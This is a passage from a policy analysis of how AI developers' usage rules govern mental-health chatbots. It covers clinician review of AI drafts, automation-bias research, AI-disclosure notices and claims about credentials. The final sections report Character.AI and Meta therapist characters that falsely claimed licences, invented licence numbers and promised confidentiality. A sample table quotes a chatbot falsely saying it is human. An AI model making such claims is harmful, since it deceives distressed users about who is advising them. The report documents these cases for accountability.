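This assumes that the service can identify which 400 conversations to send. If it can't, and clinicians read everything, the work takes about 333 hours a day, or 56 clinicians. A filter that picks out covered recommendations saves most of that time but makes mistakes. One that catches 95% of the 400 lets 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, go out unreviewed, and each of them is a breach on a literal reading of Anthropic's policy.

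Filters also flag conversations that need no review. If this one flags 5% of the 4,600 such conversations, it adds 230 to the queue.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Reviewing hours | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the covered conversations | 400 | 27 | 5 |
| Filter with 95% detection and 5% false alarms | 610 | 41 | 7 |
| Every conversation | 5,000 | 333 | 56 |

The deployer can make the filter more sensitive so that it misses fewer than 20 messages, but it will then usually raise more false alarms. How sensitive it should be depends on what the missed messages contain. Twenty unreviewed suggestions about lithium are a much bigger problem than twenty about breathing exercises.

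Five clinicians are enough only if subscribers can wait for answers. Twenty-seven hours of review a day is slightly more than one reviewer on duty around the clock could do, so a service that offers quick answers at any hour needs at least two on duty at all times. That requires 48 hours of reviewing time and eight clinicians a day, with little spare capacity for a busy evening. With only five clinicians, each would approve up to 90 drafts a day and, under Anthropic's clause, remain responsible for every one.

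### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Review protects subscribers only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong. Recent experiments suggest they often don't, though results vary a good deal with the task.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

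That is good news for doctors who use AI, but a reviewer has a different job, which is to catch the AI's mistakes. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published let us work out how the physicians would have done at that. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. CORA was right in the other 644, but the physicians reached a wrong answer in 67 of them. If they had been approving CORA's drafts, they would have removed 31 errors and added 67. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who had seen its answers.

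The test probably understates what a clinician can contribute, because the physicians answered exam-style questions and had no patient to talk to. But they also had an advantage, because they committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, whereas a clinician working through a queue normally reads the draft first.

The sources CORA displayed seem to have made a large difference. When the physicians had the right answer and CORA didn't, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the result doesn't prove that citations caused the deference. It is still a concern for deployers that plan to speed up review by attaching references to every draft.

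Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of this bias. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

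The largest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the cases with wrong suggestions, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few deployers would launch a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a wrong suggestion than of how much harm a real service would do.

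A product with a low error rate can look much safer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations made with its help, or 2.3%. In 12 cases, one in ten of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations, a pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. These pathologists could check the AI against the tissue images, whereas a clinician reading a chat transcript can't check whether the user described their symptoms fully.

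*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a somewhat reassuring result from a randomised trial of an intake chatbot in real consultations. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't, and concluded that the doctors were not copying its output. This could mean that the doctors were careful, or that they paid the chatbot little attention. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

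In the g-AMIE study by Vedadi and colleagues, doctors reviewing the notes judged that about 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically. Yet independent doctors found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. The reviewers were also limited by what g-AMIE had asked. It covered about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than the human clinicians did, but a reviewer who reads only the transcript may never learn about the rest.

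Experience seems to help reviewers resist wrong outputs, which supports Anthropic's requirement for a qualified reviewer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of deferring to a wrong estimate were less than a tenth as high for residents with more training. The researchers want a larger study to confirm this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also finds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. The second finding is a concern for mental health, where a reviewer has no scan or blood test to consult.

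None of these experiments had therapists review a chatbot's messages. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that psychologists may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them, but the trial it cites to demonstrate this involved physicians. Failing to act is a particular danger when clinicians see only the conversations that a filter flagged, because they have no reason to think about the 20 that it missed.

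### Safeguard, formality or barrier

Catching wrong diagnoses is only one reason for review. A subscriber usually can't tell a sound reply from one that is well written but wrong, while a clinician at least has a chance. She can also do things the model can't, such as phoning the subscriber or arranging urgent care. Doctors in the g-AMIE study often added an instruction to escalate the case, and they could refuse to send a message and see the patient instead. A professional who approved a message is also accountable for it if something goes wrong.

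Sceptics can reply that review loses most of its value at 90 drafts a day. If nearly every draft is fine, the reviewer gets used to approving them, and the deployer gets a signature without a real check. Clinicians may not notice this change in themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed said that the decision always remained theirs, but three recalled a case in which an AI's output had come close to swaying them strongly.

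In *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?*, Muldowney and Bender read OpenAI's 2025 wording as leaving users with the blame, much like the lawyers who saw it as a liability shield. They also hold that nobody should use a chatbot for medical advice. Their complaint about blame arguably fits Anthropic's new clause better than the OpenAI text they criticised. Anthropic's clause makes a tired contractor responsible for a bad draft she approves, even if her employer set the pace of work.

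To make review less of a formality, a deployer could cap the number of drafts reviewed per hour and insert known errors into the queue to see how many its reviewers catch. None of the developers requires either measure, but without something like the second, a deployer can't really know whether its review is meaningful. Asking the model to explain its output probably wouldn't help. *AI Consilium* (2026), which surveys the trials, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

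The objection that review limits access is harder to answer. Many people use a cheap app because they can't get an appointment, and the reviewers have to come from the same overstretched professions. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* describes demand for primary care as far exceeding supply, and clinicians who spend time approving drafts have less time for patients. If the deployer can't afford a reviewer, the subscriber gets general information or nothing.

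Recent trials strengthen this objection. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians who used GPT-4 for decisions on patient care did better than those without it, but took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found similar results for diagnosis. If the model alone does about as well as the model with a doctor, requiring review delays help and adds little accuracy.

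Defenders of review can answer that these trials used written cases, in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. A distressed subscriber may not mention that she overdosed last year. Similar average scores can also hide rare errors that do great harm. And a review requirement doesn't cut people off from help altogether, because Anthropic exempts some content from it.

The evidence for review seems strongest where a single mistake could be serious and a competent reviewer would recognise it, as with a dangerous drug combination. It is much weaker for a suggestion to try another behavioural exercise, where the likely harm is small and the reviewer has little to check the suggestion against. Anthropic requires the same advance approval in both cases if the exercise counts as treatment. OpenAI's wording would let a deployer treat them differently, but the deployer would have to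 guess what OpenAI considers appropriate.

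## What must users be told about the AI?

The subscriber doesn't see a clinician's review, so what she knows about the AI depends on what the deployer tells her. A chatbot notice says that she is talking to an AI. An advice notice says that AI helped produce advice or a decision about her, even if a human passed it on to her. A care disclaimer says that the product doesn't replace professional care.

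Anthropic requires chatbot notices and advice notices, but its usage policy doesn't require a care disclaimer. OpenAI has no general rule on any of these three messages, though it requires a notice for some AI voices.

### Anthropic's two notices

Anthropic requires deployers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. The rule covers every consumer-facing chatbot, even a simple sleep coach, and AI agents that communicate directly with people outside the business. Deployers must show the notice at least at the beginning of each chat session or in the product interface. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, but a permanent "AI" label beside the chat window would meet the requirement, and it suits apps in which the conversation is one long thread with no obvious sessions. Anthropic doesn't require deployers to repeat the notice during a session, although some statutes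 do.

The advice notice goes to anyone who receives advice, or is the subject of a decision, based on a High-risk AI Recommendation. The deployer must make sure they are "clearly told that AI was used to produce it". This applies even to people who never open the app, such as a patient whose place on a waiting list depends on a model's ranking.

The disclosure requirement also seems to cover people who receive wholly favourable decisions, because the exemption for those decisions applies only to human review. Anthropic adds that "legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which could suggest that it leaves disclosure in these cases to the law. The safer reading is that the business should still tell the patient that AI was involved.

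Neither notice has to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Anthropic's 2024 policy required businesses to disclose "that you are using our services", which, read literally, meant naming the supplier. It also allowed them to tell "customers or end users", so a vendor could argue that telling the hospital that bought its tool was enough. Now the notice has to reach the patient, so the vendor needs the hospital to pass it on and would be wise to put this in their contract.

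A single label may serve as both notices if the chatbot gives the advice, because the subscriber already knows what is writing to her. It works less well in a service where clinicians sometimes take over the chat. If the label still reads "AI" when a nurse is typing, the subscriber can't tell whose judgement she is getting, so the label should change whenever the chat passes between the AI and a clinician.

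### OpenAI's rules for text and voice

OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in its usage policies but does not require deployers to tell users they are talking to an AI. An app that tells users its chatbot is human breaks the rule, but one that shows a chat window without identifying the chatbot as an AI probably doesn't, unless something else about the product misleads them. OpenAI's summary of the November 2026 changes does not mention disclosure.

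Stricter rules for voice products appear in separate documents. OpenAI's service terms require customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description, to disclose clearly that AI generated the speech and to hold their end users to the same requirement. OpenAI also asks developers, in its guide to custom voices, to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and to preserve watermarks and other signs that it is synthetic.

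The rule for ordinary voice apps is less clear. OpenAI's developer guide *Text to speech* says the company's usage policies require disclosure of AI voices, but the policies in force since November 2026 contain no such clause. The guide may bind deployers anyway, because the service terms require API customers and their end users to follow the applicable documentation.

OpenAI has also announced a broader duty in posts about its Realtime API, which developers use to build live voice agents. *Introducing the Realtime API*, the 2024 beta announcement, says the company's policies require developers to make clear to users that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) and *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) repeat the requirement, although the usage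 policies no longer contained it by the time of the 2026 post. A launch announcement is a weak basis for finding a breach of contract, but it is good evidence of what OpenAI expects.

A mood app built on an OpenAI model might therefore need an AI notice in its voice version but not in its text version. This is strange for a mental-health product, since text gives users fewer clues that they aren't talking to a person. A deployer can avoid the question by labelling both versions.

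### What became of OpenAI's medical disclaimer

OpenAI used to require more. Under its February 2023 policy, deployers of all chatbots had to disclose that users were interacting with an AI. Consumer-facing products in medicine, finance and law also had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and "its potential limitations". Even with a disclaimer, the policy banned telling someone that they had, or did not have, a health condition.

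Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API* (2024), a lawyer's guide for digital-health companies, recommends tailoring the disclaimer to the product and suggests that it might mention whether humans supervise the service. The guide appeared on 18 January 2024, eight days after OpenAI replaced the policy it describes.

The January 2024 policy narrowed both duties. OpenAI no longer required chatbots to give the notice where the use of AI was obvious. It required disclosure of AI assistance and its limits only for tailored advice, which a qualified professional also had to review. An app that gave general health information no longer needed the medical disclaimer, though it might still need the chatbot notice.

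OpenAI removed both duties from its usage policies in October 2025. The new rule on tailored advice still required a professional's involvement but not the disclosure. In the changelog, OpenAI described the revision only as a move to a universal set of policies.

The remaining clause, in OpenAI's service terms, disclaims diagnosis and treatment. It gives the deployer notice but does not require the deployer to warn anyone else.

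OpenAI and Anthropic warn users that their own health products are not for diagnosis or treatment and disclaim liability for the accuracy of health outputs, according to *Health Care Without the Hospital*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green's analysis of ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. Users of an independent app built on the same models get a similar warning only if the deployer chooses to give it or the law requires it.

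### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google bans misrepresenting where content came from "by claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". A deployer breaks this rule only if it makes a false claim and means to deceive, so an unlabelled chatbot that never claims to be human doesn't obviously break it. Because the rule covers only claims that content was created "solely" by a human, a clinician can also rewrite half of an AI draft and call the result a joint effort without breaking it.

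Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services goes further. Customers must disclose when AI generates output, decisions or actions, so that users are unlikely to believe they are dealing with a real person. The requirement covers both the mood app's chat window and an automated decision about a patient.

Meta's acceptable use policy for the Llama 4 models forbids presenting their output as human-generated. It also requires deployers to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers, which is the closest any of these developers comes to requiring a care disclaimer. If a deployer knows that its app sometimes misses signs of mania, the rule seems to require it to tell subscribers, and a standard line about seeing a doctor would not be enough.

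| Developer | Chatbot notice | Advice notice | Care disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for consumer-facing chatbots and agents | Yes, for high-risk recommendations | No |
| OpenAI | For some voice products; no general duty for text | No | No |
| Google | No, but no false claims of human authorship | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, for AI-generated output and decisions | No |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No, but no presenting output as human | No | Partly, through the duty to disclose known dangers |

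### Wording for a mental-health app

The examples below assume a mood app with a chatbot called Maya. The company that runs the app also employs a psychiatrist, Dr Osei. The verdicts are interpretations of the two developers' policies and cover only disclosure. If the app runs on Claude, Dr Osei must still review any high-risk advice.

| Where the words appear | Wording | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
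| Permanent label above the chat | "Maya, your AI companion" | Complies | Complies |
| First message, with no label anywhere | "Hi, I'm Maya. I'm here whenever you need to talk." | Breach | **Unclear** for text; probably a breach for voice |
| Terms of service only | "We may use automated technologies to support you." | Breach | **Unclear** for text; probably a breach for voice |
| Reply to a user who asks whether Maya is a person | "Yes, I'm real, and I'm listening." | Breach, even with an AI label | Breach, as deceit |
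| Message about changing a dose, drafted by AI | "Dr Osei has reviewed this advice. AI helped to produce it." | Complies | Complies |
| The same message | "From Dr Osei" | Breach if the model produced the advice | Probably complies |
| The same message | "We use modern tools to answer you faster." | Breach, because it doesn't clearly mention AI | Probably complies |

Anthropic objects to personas that mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human. Maya's name alone is acceptable, because most people will understand that an "AI companion" with a first name is still an AI. A photograph of a smiling woman and a story about her childhood would make the label harder to believe. Instructing Maya never to admit to being an AI would be worse, because a user who asks sincerely would get a false answer.

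Dr Osei's message is harder to classify because the patient can't see who did what. If Dr Osei decides to lower the dose and asks the model to explain her decision in plain English, the patient probably doesn't need to be told about the AI, because Anthropic excludes carrying out a decision a person has already made. If the model read the patient's complaint about side effects and proposed the lower dose, the patient does need to be told, even if Dr Osei agreed. The two messages could be identical, so a clinic that can't keep track of which is which would do better to put the notice on both.

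The company could also add a care disclaimer, such as "Maya can't diagnose or treat you. Please contact your doctor for medical advice." No developer in the table requires this disclaimer, and it doesn't change how the policies classify Maya's replies, but it's sensible to include.

### What people do once they know

Telling people that AI was involved in health advice usually lowers their trust in it, at least in experiments. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people written medical advice across two studies, attributing identical advice to a physician, an AI or a physician working with AI. Participants who believed AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. This was true even when a physician was also involved, so a clinic that pays for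 human review may still lose trust when it discloses its use of AI.

The effect may be smaller when the message comes from a patient's own health system. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient panel at Duke Health in the United States. The respondents slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies to the human ones. They were a little less satisfied when they learned that AI had written a reply, but more than three-quarters were satisfied whatever the researchers told them about the author. Both studies used hypothetical messages, so neither shows what patients would do with advice about their own treatment.

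For a companion app, the more relevant outcome is whether people feel heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans. Recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Labeling replies as AI-written can therefore take away part of the benefit the app sells.

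In January 2023, Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, reported something similar on social media. He wrote that about 4,000 people had received messages that volunteers composed with help from GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Recipients rated these messages more highly than messages written by humans alone, but he said they stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Critics objected that the recipients had not given informed consent. Morris's account is a company anecdote rather than a controlled trial, though it fits the laboratory results.

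Knowing that they are talking to an AI can also make it easier for users to open up. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person controlled it. This is an advantage for a mental-health app, because shame keeps many people from telling anyone how bad they feel. On this evidence, hiding the AI could lead users to say less.

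In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018), 98 participants talked about their feelings or about facts with a partner whom the researchers described as a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts, and there was no clear difference in benefit between the two partner descriptions. A person wrote all the replies, so the study isolates the effect of the label but provides little evidence about the quality of a real chatbot.

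Lower trust would be useful if it made people more sceptical of bad advice than of good advice. Reis and colleagues could not test this, because all their participants in a given scenario read the same advice. In the automation bias experiments, clinicians believed that the suggestions came from an AI, and many still accepted wrong ones. A notice seems more likely to make people slightly warier of all advice than to help them spot a dangerous reply.

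Businesses also have a commercial reason not to tell users they are talking to an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call. People seeking support may react differently, but a business that expected even a fraction of this loss would be tempted to make its notice small. This is an argument for a clear rule, because without one, an honest company risks losing subscribers to a company that hides its AI.

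### Can repeated reminders do harm?

Users can forget a notice shown at the start of a long conversation, but repeating it may not make them safer. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that reminders are unlikely to do much to protect people who deliberately seek out a chatbot, because they already know what it is. Reminding an isolated person that her main source of support isn't human could also make her feel more alone. This risk is presumably greatest just after she has described something painful.

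This opinion article does not report a trial of reminders, but earlier work by Laestadius and other colleagues supports part of its argument. In *Too human and not human enough*, they analysed 582 posts from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt they had to look after its needs. People can evidently know that a companion is software and still respond to it as if it had feelings, so telling them again doesn't address the attachment.

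Supporters of reminders can point to users who lose track of what they are talking to, perhaps during a psychotic episode or after months of role-play. A reminder could steady one of these users but hurt someone who is merely lonely. Nobody seems to know how to tell the two groups apart reliably, or how often a reminder should appear. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

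Anthropic's rule avoids most of this problem because a permanent label satisfies it without interrupting anyone. A deployer that wants to do more could have the chatbot answer honestly when users ask what it is, and correct users who seem to believe it is a person. That gives the information to the people who need it, though correcting them depends on the model detecting their confusion.

### Disclaimers in the models' own answers

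Deployers may not be able to rely on the model to supply the care disclaimer by itself. Older models often did, but newer ones do so less often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured this decline in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*. They put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, and showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions to models that can interpret images.

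| Type of task | Earliest year | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a disclaimer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2022 | 26.3% | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 2023 | 19.6% | 1.05% |

The researchers searched the answers for phrases that acknowledged the AI's lack of medical qualification. Advice to see a doctor did not count on its own, so the figures don't measure how often models refer people to professionals. A referral may matter more to a patient than a statement that the AI is not a doctor. Still, given these figures, a deployer who wants a disclaimer can't rely on the model to add one. The study tested the models directly rather than through apps, which could display their own warning or instruct the model to include one.

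The decline happened over roughly the same years in which OpenAI narrowed and then dropped its requirement that deployers provide disclaimers. But the study covered several developers' models and doesn't establish why the disclaimers disappeared. One innocent explanation is that users found them tiresome. People also learn to skip a warning that appears on every answer, including harmless ones about vitamin C. When warnings almost never appear, though, someone about to act on a misread X-ray probably won't see one.

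### Disclosure as a matter of consent

Notices may do little to stop people relying on bad advice, and they can make support feel less supportive. One reason to give them anyway is that they help users give informed consent, even where they change nobody's behaviour. A subscriber deciding whether to trust Maya with an account of an assault needs to know that Maya is an AI. She might be glad that no human is listening, or she might want someone who understands from experience and owes her a professional duty of confidentiality.

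Koko's critics made essentially this complaint. The higher ratings did not resolve it, because people can prefer a message and still object to how it was written. The complaint also applies to decisions. A patient who learns that AI helped put her near the bottom of a waiting list may do nothing about it, but she now has a reason to ask whether anyone read her file.

Consent also gives some guidance on how much disclosure is enough. The subscriber must understand what she is talking to before she confides in it, and get an honest answer if she asks again later, but the app doesn't have to interrupt her every few minutes to remind her. Even with a notice, she has little choice if the only alternative to Maya is a six-month wait for a therapist.

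## What may a business not claim about its assistant?

A business can tell subscribers that Maya is an AI and still mislead them about what Maya is qualified to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid businesses to claim falsely that an assistant holds a professional licence. Their rules are less clear on whether a business may call its assistant a therapist or say it can do a therapist's work. Neither company separately prohibits claims that an app treats a condition, such as "reduces depression", so a false claim of this kind would have to fall under a general ban on deception.

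Advertisements often combine these claims, but a business can make one without the others. A business could truthfully report that its app reduced depression in a trial while making clear that the app has no licence. Another could call its app a therapist without promising any results.

### Licences and credentials

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has told customers that they may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization". Its October 2025 policy had no such sentence, and its summary of the latest changes does not mention the addition.

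The sentence directly follows the rule on tailored advice, but its wording also covers products that don't give such advice. A sleep coach that offers only general tips would apparently break it by displaying a "board-certified" badge. The sentence also applies when a professional is involved. Employing Dr Osei may allow Maya to give some advice that requires a licence, but it doesn't allow the company to call Maya licensed.

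The restriction covers claims about "the AI itself", so a business may still describe its staff. It may say, for example, that Dr Osei is a licensed psychiatrist who reviews messages about medication, as long as both claims are true.

What counts as implying a credential is less clear, and OpenAI gives no examples. Unlike an invented licence number, the name "Dr Maya" or a picture of Maya in a white coat beside a framed diploma suggests a qualification without stating it. "Authorization" probably means permission to practise a profession, so a false claim that a regulator had cleared the app as a medical device would fit better under OpenAI's ban on deceit.

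Anthropic bans using its models to "misrepresent professional credentials", in the same item that covers fake IDs and forged licences. A chatbot that falsely claims to hold a licence misrepresents credentials, though the ban is most obviously aimed at people who want false diplomas.

OpenAI's wording is better suited to policing advertising because it covers what the customer states, whoever writes the words. Anthropic's prohibitions concern what people do with its models, and a copywriter who types "licensed AI therapist" onto a website by hand hasn't used Claude to write the claim. Anthropic could reply that the company used Claude to develop a deceptive product, which it also bans.

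Neither company explains what happens if the assistant claims a licence without being instructed to. The deployer could say that it never made the claim, but its product did, and the subscriber can't tell the difference. Deployers would be wise to instruct the model to deny holding a licence and then test whether it does.

### Calling the assistant a therapist

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bans the word "therapist". Anthropic bans personas that pass as human, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. An assistant called an "AI therapist" is not presented as human, so the title alone probably complies.

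Under OpenAI's policy, whether a business can give its assistant a particular title depends on whether the title implies a credential. "AI psychiatrist" almost certainly does, because psychiatrists are doctors. "AI therapist" is less certain, because some places let anyone use the word and others restrict it or similar titles by law. "Coach" and "companion" carry much less risk.

A business that advertises its assistant as a therapist would also struggle to argue that the assistant's replies are only wellness content, which Anthropic exempts from human review.

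### Claims of expertise

Google has the most direct rule on claims about what an assistant can do. It bans "facilitating misleading claims of expertise or capability" in sensitive areas, including health, if the claims are meant to deceive. An advertisement that promised the skill of a clinical psychologist would claim expertise even if it never mentioned a licence.

Google's policy of March 2023 banned misleading claims of expertise or capability, "particularly in sensitive areas", but only in content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". That condition was in the heading and applied to the whole list. Google has since moved the condition about intent to the item itself, which does not weaken the rule. The current rule may even be a little broader for health products, because "facilitating" seems to include helping someone else to make the claim.

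Where a rule requires intent to deceive, a founder who wrongly believes that her app is as good as a psychologist still has a defence. OpenAI's sentence on credentials doesn't require intent, so a founder who wrongly believed that her assistant held a certification would still break it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no separate rule on claims of expertise. Falsely comparing an assistant to a psychologist could count as deceit under OpenAI's policy. It could also violate Anthropic's ban on false or misleading information about medical, health or science issues. That ban does not mention intent, although its heading refers to "disinformation", which usually implies intent.

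### Unlicensed practice

Google uses different terms for Health AI Developer Foundations, its collection of open models for health applications. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) keeps the 2023 wording on expertise, perhaps because it dates from 14 November 2024, about a month before Google revised its general policy.

These terms also twice ban the unlicensed practice of a profession, once under illegal activities and once under misleading content. The repetition has some effect because a business can break the ban on illegal activities without intending to mislead anyone. A business that openly described its app as an unlicensed AI doctor could still be practising medicine unlawfully. Customers also must not allow others to use the models for unlicensed practice, and the terms extend to models derived from Google's.

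Meta's acceptable use policy for the Llama 4 models bans the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of any profession, including medical and health practices. Google's general policy has no equivalent clause, although it bans breaking the law.

These clauses are mainly about conduct, but sometimes a claim is enough to break a licensing law. Pennsylvania prohibits people and companies from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals without a licence. A business that did this through a chatbot built on one of Google's open health models could breach Google's terms even if the chatbot never diagnosed anyone. As with OpenAI's rule on tailored advice, the deployer needs to know the local law to understand the developer's policy.

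### Claims that the app works

A claim about results, such as "reduces depression", may be true of an app that has no licence and no human-sounding persona. If the claim is false, OpenAI could treat it as deceit or fraud. Anthropic could treat it as misleading health information, or treat the app as a deceptive product. Google bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", and its rule on misleading claims of "capability" might apply too, since the claim is about what the app can do. Google also prohibits misleading claims about harmful health practices, which could cover an advertisement that told people to replace their medication with an app.

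None of these rules specifies how much evidence a business needs. Suppose the company behind Maya surveys 40 subscribers after a month, 30 say they feel less depressed, and the company adopts the slogan "Maya reduces depression". The survey doesn't establish this, because some people would have improved anyway, and those who disliked Maya may have cancelled before the survey. Anthropic's word "misleading" describes the slogan better than OpenAI's word "deceit", because the company may believe what it says.

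OpenAI lets people build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Its service terms require everything a builder publishes about a GPT to be "complete, accurate, and not misleading" at all times. A builder who advertised the survey result would arguably have to mention the people who had left. This is the strictest rule on efficacy claims in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts, but it does not cover an independent app that uses the model through the API.

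OpenAI's general disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't bar customers from making any particular claim.

There is a reasonable case for leaving efficacy claims to regulators. A developer would struggle to judge the clinical evidence for thousands of health products, but it can tell that a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence is false without reading any trials. But an efficacy claim can do at least as much harm as a false claim to a licence. Someone who believes that an app treats depression may put off seeing a doctor, even if she knows the app has no licence.

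### The therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio

The best-documented examples of false credentials come from Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. Twenty-two consumer, privacy, labour and democracy groups asked US regulators in June 2025 to investigate both services. They sent the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorney general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington DC.

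Character.AI's most popular therapist character introduced itself as "a licensed CBT therapist" and had more than 46 million interactions. It told the groups' testers that it had worked in therapy since 1999 and held two counselling credentials. When they asked for a licence number, it said its code of ethics did not allow it to give one. A Meta character claimed to hold licences in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. Characters on both services also promised confidentiality, although the companies' terms let them use the chats for purposes such as product development and marketing.

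The testers also created a "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to have a North Carolina licence and gave a number that the testers could not find in the state social work board's records. The transcripts can't establish how often characters make such claims, but they show that a truthful description may not stop the model from inventing a licence. A deployer therefore needs to test its assistant as well as instruct it.

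The groups also argued that the companies deceived consumers by prohibiting professional advice in their terms while promoting characters that offered it. Character.AI told users not to submit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice", and Meta told them not to solicit professional advice from its AIs. Both rules restricted what users could do. Read literally, Meta's rule meant that a depressed person breached the terms by asking a therapist character for help.

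Character.AI and Meta also ran the models behind the characters, so no separate developer could cut off their access. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, can suspend a wellbeing company that rents a model from them.

The groups asked regulators to investigate the companies and hold them accountable. They also wanted Character.AI to prevent users from creating characters who are licensed mental health providers, doctors or lawyers, as it already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

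In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns a character called Emilie, whose description reads "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

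Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, but not Meta, and wants the court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. Under its Medical Practice Act, the state does not have to show that Emilie harmed anyone. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* attributes the case to the state's own investigation. The groups' complaint may have influenced the suit, but there is little evidence that it did. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026) welcomes the suit and recalls the organisation's complaint without claiming credit.

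In Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, a Character.AI spokesperson did not comment directly on the suit but said that the characters are fictional and that every chat contains prominent disclaimers. This is a fair defence of Emilie's description, which reads like the start of a role-play. It is a less convincing defence of the licence number, because someone who describes symptoms and then asks about a licence may be trying to find out whether the doctor is real. A deployer that relied on Anthropic's exception for disclosed fiction would have the same difficulty.

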